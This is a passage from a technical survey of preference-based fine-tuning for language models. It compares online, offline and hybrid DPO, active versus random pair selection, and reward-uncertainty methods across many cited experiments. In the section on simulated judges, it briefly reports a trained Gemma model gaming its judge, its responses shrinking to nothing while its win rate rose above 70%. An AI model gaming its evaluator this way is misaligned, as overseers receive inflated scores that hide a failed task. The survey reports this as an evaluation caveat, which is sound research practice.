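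### What the theory assumes and what the experiments found

The online result assumes that the best policy has the linear softmax form, that its responses vary in every feature direction, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. If the labeller is an AI judge with different preferences, the policy converges to the judge's preferences. The formulas above also assume that the true rewards stay bounded as R grows. Otherwise DPO can need e^(2M) times as many comparisons, where M is the largest reward difference. A similar factor appears in the computable error bound.

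Even with bounded rewards, the theorem's constants are too large for planning data collection, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular number of comparisons. With ten features, R = 3 and β = 1/3, c is more than 2.5 million before including a further logarithmic factor, so each batch of 400c in the example would contain over a billion comparisons.

The experiments are more encouraging. In the first, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to summarise posts, and a larger Pythia reward model supplied the labels. Online DPO kept improving over five rounds. Offline DPO, which made five passes through the labels from the first round, stopped improving early and then got worse.

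The second experiment used general chat prompts and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. A reward model again provided the labels. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 75.9 | 52.5 |
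| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% | 76.5 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO, round 1 | 39.8% | 76.8 | 53.6 |
| Online DPO, round 2 | 43.2% | 77.4 | 54.9 |
| Online DPO, round 3 | 45.4% | 77.3 | 55.5 |

Online DPO scored about 4 points higher than offline DPO on instruction following and slightly lower on TruthfulQA. But the online runs received new labels in every round, while the offline runs reused theirs. The difference therefore reflects both better coverage and more labels, and these experiments can't show how much each contributed.

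A developer who already has a reward model can also train the policy directly on differences between the model's scores, without turning them into labels. This removes the random noise in the labels, so the guaranteed error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. It can't fall below the reward model's own error, though, so new scores from a model that can't score humour accurately would not fill a gap in the humour data. One such method, REBEL, peaked at 43.8% on AlpacaEval after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. A version that subtracts what the policy has already learned reached 44.1% after five rounds and was still improving slowly.

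### Combining old comparisons with new ones

A fairer test gives offline and hybrid learners the same number of labels. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran one in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, using a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. A larger reward model labelled the comparisons in place of humans, so the experimenters could measure the true reward exactly. The offline learners had 77,000 old comparisons, while the hybrid learner had 25,000 old ones and collected 52,000 new ones over three rounds.

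| Method | Comparisons | Average true reward | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 77,000 old | 2.15 | 50% |
| Multi-step rejection sampling | 77,000 old | 2.59 | 63% |
| Hybrid DPO | 25,000 old, 52,000 new | 2.67 | 67% |

Hybrid DPO clearly beat offline DPO with the same number of labels, so the new comparisons were more useful than the old ones they replaced. But multi-step rejection sampling achieved about 85% of hybrid DPO's gain in reward with no new labels from the judge. It fits a reward model to the old comparisons, uses that model to label fresh responses, and trains on those in several steps. Much of the benefit here seems to have come from training on fresh responses, even with imperfect labels. A model closely related to the starting model had written the old responses, so their coverage was probably better than that of a dataset inherited from another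 developer.

#### When the old data already cover the best policy

Xiong and colleagues analyse two versions of their method. In the simpler one, the policy that looks best so far generates one response in each pair, and a reference policy generates the other. This version doesn't explore deliberately, so its guarantee requires the old data to cover the difference between the best policy and the reference policy. When the old and new datasets are about the same size, this condition limits the best policy's concentrability coefficient. Similar sizes are realistic, as Meta's Llama 2 project started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million of its own.

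Pessimistic offline learning needs the same kind of coverage. Xiong and colleagues argue that new labels are still useful because, as the current policy approaches the best one, comparing it with the reference policy provides information about how the best policy differs from the reference. Their main bound uses the data matrix of the old and new comparisons together, so it can account for this benefit. But their final rate leaves it out, so the theorem doesn't show how many new labels the old data save.

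The other version is for old data that do not cover the best policy. It draws the second response from an exploring policy, which moves toward the feature differences that are most uncertain relative to the current policy. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps this policy from moving further than the expected information justifies. Regardless of what the old data contain, the learner then needs about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons for a loss of ε, where γ is the smallest label curvature. This uncertainty has no exact formula for a neural network, so developers have to approximate the exploring policy, for example with a different training checkpoint, a different sampling temperature, or the best of several responses according to a reward model.

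#### When the old data cover only some directions

Offline data can reduce the number of new labels needed even when they don't fully cover the best policy. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) show this in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* with a method called HPO. (Song and colleagues' HyPO has a similar name but collects no new labels.) HPO adds an optimism term to the DPO loss and fits each new policy to all the new comparisons so far plus a random sample of offline ones.

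In the linear case, the loss after T new comparisons is at most of order

√(d · d_hyb / T),

apart from logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. Here d_hyb is the number of directions that the old data leave poorly explored. If the old data cover 90 of 100 features well, d_hyb is 10, and the bound needs a tenth as many new comparisons as it would with no useful old data. The old responses can all be bad ones. Comparisons between a rude email and a slightly less rude one still show how much courtesy matters, so the learner doesn't have to spend new labels on that question.

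Bose and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the loss of an online learner without old data is at least of order d/√T. The hybrid bound is lower than this whenever d_hyb is much smaller than d. They give a similar lower bound for offline learning, but it is harder to compare with the hybrid bound because it concerns a particularly difficult dataset, while the hybrid bound depends on the dataset used. For a difficult dataset, d_hyb may be as large as d.

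Old labels can mislead HPO if they get too much weight. Bose and colleagues warn that a large sample of old comparisons may hinder exploration. HPO draws the sample with replacement, so a sample ten times as large as the old dataset counts each old label about ten times. In the slang example, the only label on slang might wrongly favour it. The learner would need about two new comparisons on average to cancel that label if it counted the label once, but about 22 if it counted the label ten times.

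The definition of d_hyb doesn't prevent this, because it uses the share of old comparisons in each direction rather than their number. Once T is large enough, a direction with one label in a thousand counts as explored.

Bose and colleagues tested HPO only in a simulation, with 500 possible responses and 100 features. The offline dataset had 500 comparisons, too few for offline methods to find a good policy. With the same total number of comparisons, HPO still did better than methods that used only old comparisons or only new ones.

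#### When the old material is a set of reward models

Developers often have reward models trained for another language or a similar task. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has several of these models and does not know which are good. The learner can derive from each model the policy that would be best if that model were correct.

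Under a Kullback–Leibler penalty, a policy that performs nearly as well as the best one must also cover it. If all rewards lie between 0 and R and the policy's penalised objective is L below the best, then the average density ratio of the best policy to this one is at most

1 + κL/β, where κ = (x − 1)² / (x − 1 − ln x) and x = e^(2R/β).

For R = β = 1, κ is about 9.3, so a loss of 0.1 limits the average ratio to 1.9. The learner can therefore use the candidate policy that performs best, since its responses will be both good and informative. This wouldn't work without the penalty, because if two responses have almost the same reward, a policy that always writes the second has almost no loss but gives no information about the first.

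The old reward models reduce the number of labels needed early on if at least one of them leads to a good policy. If all of them come from data without humour, even the best candidate may be far from the best policy, and the learner has to explore as if it had no reward models. Huang and colleagues therefore add a candidate policy fitted offline to the comparisons collected so far, which becomes a good candidate once there are enough comparisons. Their practical version selects candidates by their win rate against the current policy, which is easier to estimate than their reward. They tested this version by training T5 language models to summarise text.

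The argument weakens quickly as the penalty gets smaller. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the same loss of 0.1 allows an average density ratio of nearly 500 million. For penalties of that size, which are common in practice, the theorem no longer shows that a policy with a high reward covers the best one.

### Old comparisons from a rater of unknown competence

So far, the old labels have followed the true reward. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) allows the old rater to be wrong in two ways. First, the rater's reward parameters ϑ differ from θ* by a normal error with standard deviation 1/λ in each feature. Second, the rater may choose carelessly. They prefer the first response with probability σ(b · ϑ · z), so b = 0 means they choose at random and a very large b means they almost always pick the response they think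 is better.

More labels can make up for a rater's carelessness (low b) but not for their ignorance (low λ), because labels from one person converge to that person's view. For a reward difference of 1, a rater with accurate parameters picks the better response 62% of the time if b is 0.5 and 88% of the time if b is 2. Suppose the true weight of humour is 0.5. With λ = 1, there is a 31% chance that the rater dislikes humour, and in that case a million of their labels would be strong evidence for the wrong sign. With λ = 10, the chance is less than one in a million.

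In this 2024 method, the learner uses the old comparisons to form a posterior distribution over the true reward, then learns online by posterior sampling. Because the method allows for the possibility that the rater is ignorant, the distribution stays wide even after many old labels, and new feedback can still shift it. The new feedback is numerical scores, perhaps from a particular user or a reward model. The method's guarantee also requires every possible response to have some chance of appearing in the old data.

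In simulations with ten responses and four features, five old comparisons from a mediocre rater reduced the total loss by 25% to 50%. The method did worse when the learner used the wrong value for the rater's competence, but it still beat the alternatives tested, including posterior sampling that ignores the old data.

A developer usually has to estimate the rater's competence, b. Old comparisons alone are not enough for this, because they depend only on the product of b and ϑ. A careful rater who thinks humour matters a little can give the same labels as a careless one who thinks it matters a lot. The labels also don't show how far ϑ is from θ*. To estimate that gap, the developer needs prior knowledge or new feedback from the people whose preferences the policy is meant to serve.

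Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, extend the approach to multi-step tasks where the new feedback is comparisons instead of scores. Their method, PSPL, chooses these comparisons by posterior sampling. The upper bound on its final loss shrinks as the old dataset grows and as the rater becomes more competent.

For a rater with limited knowledge, the bound also falls to zero as new comparisons accumulate, which can be right only if the new labels reflect the true reward. In the practical version of PSPL, new and old labels both depend on the rater's own ϑ, so new comparisons from the same person can fill gaps in coverage but can't correct that person's mistakes about what is good.

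### Buying more labels for responses that already exist

Even when the responses are fixed, the developer can repair some gaps by paying for more labels. In the slang example, the developer could show the slang-only email and the plain one to 20 more people. The majority of the 21 labels would be wrong about 1% of the time, compared with 27% for the single original label. Pairing the old responses differently can also help. If people have only compared funny emails with other funny emails and plain ones with other plain ones, the developer can ask for comparisons between a funny email and a plain one from the same collection. But if the collection contains no funny emails, no number of extra labels will show whether people like them.

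When actions have uncertain consequences, a further problem is that trying them out to learn their effects may be unsafe. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of treatments in intensive care. A hospital may have records of past treatments but no measure of how good each outcome was. Doctors can compare recorded cases, and the learner can choose which cases to show them.

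With labels on recorded cases, the loss of the learned policy is at most the sum of two terms:

- **Error about consequences.** This term depends on how well the records cover what the best policy would do. It shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded steps.
- **Error about the reward.** This term depends on how well the compared cases cover the best policy's reward. It shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels.

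More labels reduce only the second term. Suppose the first term is 0.3 and the second is 0.6 with 1,000 labels. The bound falls from 0.9 to 0.6 with 4,000 labels and to 0.45 with 16,000, but it never falls below 0.3. A doctor's knowledge that recovery is better than a long illness doesn't help the learner predict whether an untried drug would lead to recovery.

The learner can request a label for the pair on which plausible reward functions differ most in their predicted preference probabilities. It then rarely requests labels for very lopsided pairs, since all plausible reward functions predict nearly the same label for them. In the theorem, this method does at least as well as choosing pairs at random, but it reduces only the reward term.

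Pace and colleagues propose an alternative, Sim-OPRL, which uses the records to build a model of how patients respond to treatment, simulates new cases, and has doctors compare them. It is optimistic about the reward, so it selects treatments that might be the best, but pessimistic about situations unlike those in the records. In their tests, Sim-OPRL outperformed labelling the recorded cases. It still can't learn the real effects of a treatment that nobody recorded, because labels on a simulated case show how much doctors like the simulated outcome, not whether the treatment would produce it.

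Ordinary text generation avoids errors in predicting what an action leads to, because adding a word to a response has a known result. Developers can also have a model write new responses before paying anyone to label them. This pool of responses can be much larger than the set of labelled pairs, but it will still contain few of the responses that the model rarely writes.

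## Do better-chosen comparisons help in experiments with language models?

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues report that a language model improved as much with fewer than 20,000 comparisons collected during training as with 200,000 collected in advance. They say earlier work of this kind reduced the number of comparisons needed by a factor of two to five.

The experimenters trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, using one comparison per prompt. They simulated the raters with a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses, and the experimenters drew the label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. They then used the same simulator to compute the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the trained model's response would be preferred to the starting model's.

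The team, at Google DeepMind, compared four ways of collecting labels:

- **Offline.** The starting model writes every response. The experimenters then fit a reward model and train the policy on it.
- **Periodic.** After every 25,600 labels, they retrain both models on all the labels so far, and the new policy writes the next responses.
- **Online.** They update both models after every 64 labels. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them picked at random.
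- **Uncertainty-guided.** This works like the online method, except that a model of reward uncertainty picks the two responses.

The uncertainty model adds 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model, all using the same internal representation of the text. One network in each pair keeps its random initial weights, and the other learns from the labels. Each pair's outputs are added to the main reward estimate to give one of 100 alternative estimates. Where labels are plentiful, the trained networks cancel out the random ones, so the alternative estimates are similar. They tend to differ for responses unlike any in the comparisons.

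For each prompt, the method calculates the preference probability for all 120 possible pairs under each alternative reward, then selects the pair whose probability varies most for labeling. Suppose a pair's reward difference is 2 under half of the alternatives and −2 under the other half. The probabilities are 88% and 12%, with a variance of 0.145. If the differences are 4 and 8 instead, the gap between them is the same, but the probabilities are 98.2% and 99.97% and the variance is only 0.00008. The rule therefore avoids both lopsided pairs and well-established ties. It avoids lopsided pairs more strongly than expected information gain would, since the expected information gain from the second pair is still about a sixtieth of that from the first.

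In one of the team's examples, the prompt asked whether a comment on water intake was positive or negative. The lowest-scoring pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The highest-scoring pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

The last two methods are the relevant comparison for judging how much choosing pairs well helps, because both use fresh responses. Uncertainty-guided collection did better, but Asghari and colleagues show this only as curves and give no separate figure for the labels it saved. The tenfold saving compares the best method with the offline one, and those differ in much more than how pairs are selected. The online methods train the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the offline method uses random pairs. The online methods also add a small positive constant to every training signal, without which performance eventually collapsed.

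The team also projects a thousandfold saving at a million labels. This projection is much weaker evidence than the measured saving because it assumes that a fitted curve for offline training still holds at a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment.

### A bonus for poorly covered responses

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents DEPO, a method that changes how the policy is rewarded during training instead of picking pairs from a pool. Several earlier methods add an optimistic term to the DPO loss. This term is an average over responses generated by the current policy, which is hard to estimate from limited data. Suppose funny emails lose their first three comparisons by chance, and training then makes them so rare that the policy generates only one in 1,000 responses. A sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing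 no funny emails. The average then provides almost no information about them, and few new labels are collected that could correct the mistake.

DEPO therefore calculates a bonus from past comparisons. For a pair with feature difference z, the bonus is

b = c · √(zᵀV⁻¹z),

where V is λI plus the sum of zzᵀ over the comparisons so far. The features come from a frozen copy of the starting model, averaged over the words of the response and compressed to 512 numbers. For each recorded pair, the training objective includes the term σ(u + b), where u is the reward that DPO implies for one of the two responses. Maximising this term makes that response more likely.

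The experiment used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained for three rounds with labels from a reward model. The table compares DEPO with ordinary online DPO and with two optimistic methods, XPO and POPO. POPO comes from the same work as SE-POPO and has DEPO's optimistic term without the coverage bonus.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate on new prompts, by the training judge |
|---|---|---|
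| Online DPO | 36.1% | 72.5% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% |

DEPO's comparisons also covered the feature space more evenly. Their ten most common directions accounted for 59% of the total variation, compared with 69% for online DPO.

On AlpacaEval, however, DEPO scored 5.4 points higher than DPO, and POPO already scored 4.0 points higher. The coverage bonus also seems too weak, at the strength used, to have much effect. The experimenters scale it so that a typical pair gets a bonus of about 0.02. The pull towards a response is proportional to σ′(u + b), and a bonus of 0.02 changes this by at most 2%. Pairs unlike any earlier ones get a larger bonus, but chance may account for much of the remaining 1.4 points.

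The theorem behind DEPO also doesn't improve on the worst-case rate of d√T, though the paper presents it as an improvement. It bounds the regret from exploring for T rounds at order √(dT/γ), where γ measures how well new comparisons cover the least-covered direction. The theorem assumes that feature differences have length at most 1, so with d directions to cover, γ can't exceed 1/d. At γ = 1/d the two rates are equal, and for any smaller γ the new one is worse, apart from logarithmic factors.

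### Active against random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly compared active with random selection, using the same number of labels and the same source of responses for both. The experiments used online DPO on four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The active rule first kept the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then chose the response pairs from those prompts with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward.

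Random selection produced a higher win rate than active selection in all six comparisons with judges from the GPT-5 family. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time when trained on random pairs and 49.0% of the time when trained on actively selected pairs. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection.

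Selecting pairs did have one benefit, in that it sometimes prevented a large loss of accuracy on general benchmarks. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to be harmless with either of two other reward models, some of the runs with random pairs collapsed. Accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points on average with random pairs but hardly changed with selected ones. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with one of those reward models lost 11.5 points with random pairs and 0.9 with selected ones. In the other harmlessness tests, selecting pairs reduced the loss by about 3 points at most, and in several it didn't reduce the loss at all.

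These results count against one rule. A large implied gap means the policy is already confident about which response is better, so under the theory, the label would be expected to add little. Oh and colleagues did not test a rule based on uncertainty about the reward.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested different rules for choosing which responses to compare. They had 30 open models answer about 60,000 prompts and used each rule to pick one pair of responses per prompt. A language model scored the responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average in each pair counted as preferred. They then used each rule's dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to fit a reward model. The table shows the improvements over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

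| How the pair is chosen | Average of four benchmarks after DPO | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One high and one low posterior draw | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large Qwen model over small one, no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than choosing at random for the reward model and clearly worse for DPO. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap was better than random for both. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs improved results more than 60,000 random ones.

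This appears to conflict with a theory in which near-ties are the most informative comparisons. The conflict is partly explained by the fact that a large quality gap usually comes with a large feature difference, which also makes a label informative. In the earlier example with courtesy alone, the best pair was one on which 92% of people agree. The theory is also about how accurately the reward can be estimated from labels, while DPO uses each label to make one response more likely and the other less likely. Posterior sampling often paired two strong responses, so DPO made one of them less likely even though it was nearly as good as the other. How much random selection hurts also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection did remarkably well once the dataset was large.

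The last row is the recipe used for the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 data. It gave the best policy and by far the worst reward model, which fits the earlier concern that the responses in such pairs differ mainly in the ways a strong model differs from a weak one.

The pool of models is a likely reason large gaps helped here but not in the trial by Oh and colleagues. Thirty models of very different sizes produce responses of very different quality, so a large predicted gap is usually real. Among responses from a single policy, a large implied gap may reflect little more than that policy's habits.

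Other trials also had mixed results. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule beat random choice on Anthropic's preference data. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which selects 50 pairs per round and takes labels from a reward model, reports better label efficiency than its competitors. One competitor, an active method called APLP, did well on a Gemma model but worse than random choice on Llama 2. *ActiveDPO* also argues, reasonably, that good human labels usually cost far more than the computation needed to select them. A twentyfold increase in computing time therefore matters less when each label requires an expert.

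### Fresh responses against fixed ones

The evidence for fresh responses is stronger, but they don't help every model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, either on recorded responses from other models or on fresh responses from the model being trained. An AI judge, PairRM, labelled both sets. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round.

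| Model | Before training | Recorded responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

For Zephyr, the order reversed in the second round, with fresh responses doing better than recorded ones. After a first round on recorded responses, a second round on fresh ones raised its win rate to 33.3%, while another round on recorded ones raised it only to 23.8%.

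Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model needs varied responses in an early stage and good ones in a later stage. The results also fit the theory of coverage. A weak model rarely writes a good response, but recorded responses from stronger models can supply some. As the model improves, its own responses become more informative. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that online preference training alone cannot find good behaviour that the model rarely produces.

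A 2024 comparison by Tang and colleagues, summarised in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), found that online training kept its advantage over offline training even with larger models. It also found that policies trained offline were better at telling which of two responses people prefer, but worse at writing good ones. So having less information about preferences does not fully explain the offline policies' weakness. Song and colleagues' work on HyPO also suggests this, since HyPO improved on DPO by using fresh responses without new labels.

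### Can old labels do the work of new ones?

Many "iterative" versions of DPO collect no new human labels. Like the multi-step rejection sampling described earlier, they label new responses with a reward model fitted to the old labels. The new labels add no information to the original dataset, so any improvement has to come from using the existing information better.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) looked for the source of the improvement. They trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data and used a larger reward model to define the true preferences. They averaged each policy's win rates against the starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset. Ordinary DPO scored 63.3% and iterative DPO 72.7%. Labelling the fresh responses with the policy's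 own implied reward, instead of a separate reward model, gave a score of 66.8%. Fresh responses alone therefore account for a little over a third of the improvement here, and the separate reward model for the rest.

The separate reward model seems to help because it is less flexible than DPO's implied reward. Both use the same network, but in the 1.4-billion-parameter version the reward model adds only about 2,000 weights to turn a text into a score, while DPO's implied reward uses the whole output layer, which has about 103 million. When the experimenters replaced the training labels with random ones, DPO memorised them almost perfectly and the reward model did not.

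Preference distillation transfers some of this advantage to offline training. The developers fit a reward model to the old labels and calculate its preference probability p̂ for each recorded pair. DPO then trains towards a target of

α + (1 − α)p̂

for the preferred response, instead of 100%. With α = 0.5 and p̂ = 73%, the target is 86.5%. The policy then learns that some preferences are weak, which a single label can't show.

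| Method | Accurate labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.9 hours |
| Preference distillation | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.6 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.7 hours |

With accurate labels, distillation closed only about half of the gap, though Zhang and colleagues call its results comparable to those of iterative DPO. Distillation did better than iterative DPO when many labels were wrong, because iterative DPO turns the reward model's uncertain predictions into definite labels and then trains on the errors.

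Distillation can't fill a gap in coverage. If nobody compared funny emails with plain ones, p̂ is a guess for those pairs, and the method never trains on them anyway.

Given these results, part of online DPO's advantage over offline DPO in the online trials may come from having a separate reward model, and part from receiving more labels, as in the earlier Llama 3 experiment. Asghari and colleagues avoid the first of these confounds because all four of their methods use a reward model.

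### Does a simulated judge favour these methods?

In all the trials above that collected new labels during training, a model or a program supplied those labels. This could favour active selection in two ways, though it doesn't do so automatically, because random selection gets its labels from the same judge.

The simulated labels may match the learner's assumptions too well. Asghari and colleagues draw labels from a Bradley–Terry model and fit a Bradley–Terry model to them, so each label is as informative as the formula implies. Human labelers get tired and overlook errors, and they may be less sensitive to the differences that an active rule selects. If their sensitivity, in the sense of Xing's attention factor, were half as high on those pairs as on random ones, each label would carry about a quarter of the information. That would cancel a fourfold reduction in the number of labels needed.

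The other problem is that the judge scoring a model often also supplied the labels it was trained on. In the trial by Oh and colleagues, one Gemma model's average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%. With a more efficient method, a model may exploit such flaws in the judge sooner. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far better judge than the small reward model in that trial, but the same simulator still supplies both the labels and the scores.

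Trials with other sources of labels are less favourable, with one exception. Selecting uncertain pairs didn't beat random selection with the judge that gave scores from 1 to 5, and the margin rule did worse than random selection with labels from GPT-5. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) used crowd-sourced human labels in one experiment, and none of its active methods beat the random version of the same method. The tasks involved controlling simulated bodies, so this result may not carry over to text.

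The exception is a programming test of DEPO, in which the program that passed more test cases won the comparison. These labels have no Bradley–Terry noise, and they don't come from a judge that the model could exploit. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 18.8% of medium problems after training with DEPO, 15.0% with POPO and 14.5% with online DPO. On hard problems, the methods differed by about one percentage point or less.

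These trials also differ in their selection rules, response pools and training methods, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the simulator alone. A Bradley–Terry reward model can also still predict preferences well when they do not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model to define the true preferences, a Bradley–Terry reward model correctly predicted 82% of its choices, more than a smaller language model trained to predict them.

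### Uncertainty when the features also change

The measure zᵀΣ⁻¹z has a guarantee only if the features are fixed and the reward is linear in them. Training the whole network changes the features, so a data matrix Σ computed from earlier features no longer describes the current ones. Recomputing Σ helps, but the new features are themselves estimated from the labels, and the formula treats them as known.

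Suppose all the comparisons so far concern courtesy, and the network has learned to represent emails by courtesy alone. If a funny email and a plain one are equally courteous, they have almost the same features. Their feature difference is close to zero, so the formula gives almost no uncertainty for the pair, even though nobody has compared them.

DEPO takes its features from a frozen model so that they do not change, but the policy's implied reward may not be linear in them. The experiments also use a multiplier that keeps the typical bonus constant, instead of the one from the theorem. The resulting bonus can rank pairs by how unfamiliar they are, but it no longer gives a confidence interval.

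Asghari and colleagues train the shared network using the main reward estimate. They train 100 small networks on top of it, which differ only in how they turn its representation into a reward, so if the representation leaves out humour, all 100 do too. They leave uncertainty about deeper layers to future work.

Zhou and Biyik go further by allowing uncertainty in every layer. They restrict the weights to a small set of directions, found from an initial round of training, and update a normal distribution over those directions after each label. In their control tasks, the uncertainty estimates were at least as well calibrated as those from four common alternatives. However, the method misses any uncertainty outside the chosen directions because it treats the weights as certain there.

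The starting model may matter more than the method of estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty in language-model rewards, including ensembles and methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain. Model size and the choice of starting model made the most difference, and models already tuned for judging responses worked better as starting points than the generic models used in most earlier studies.
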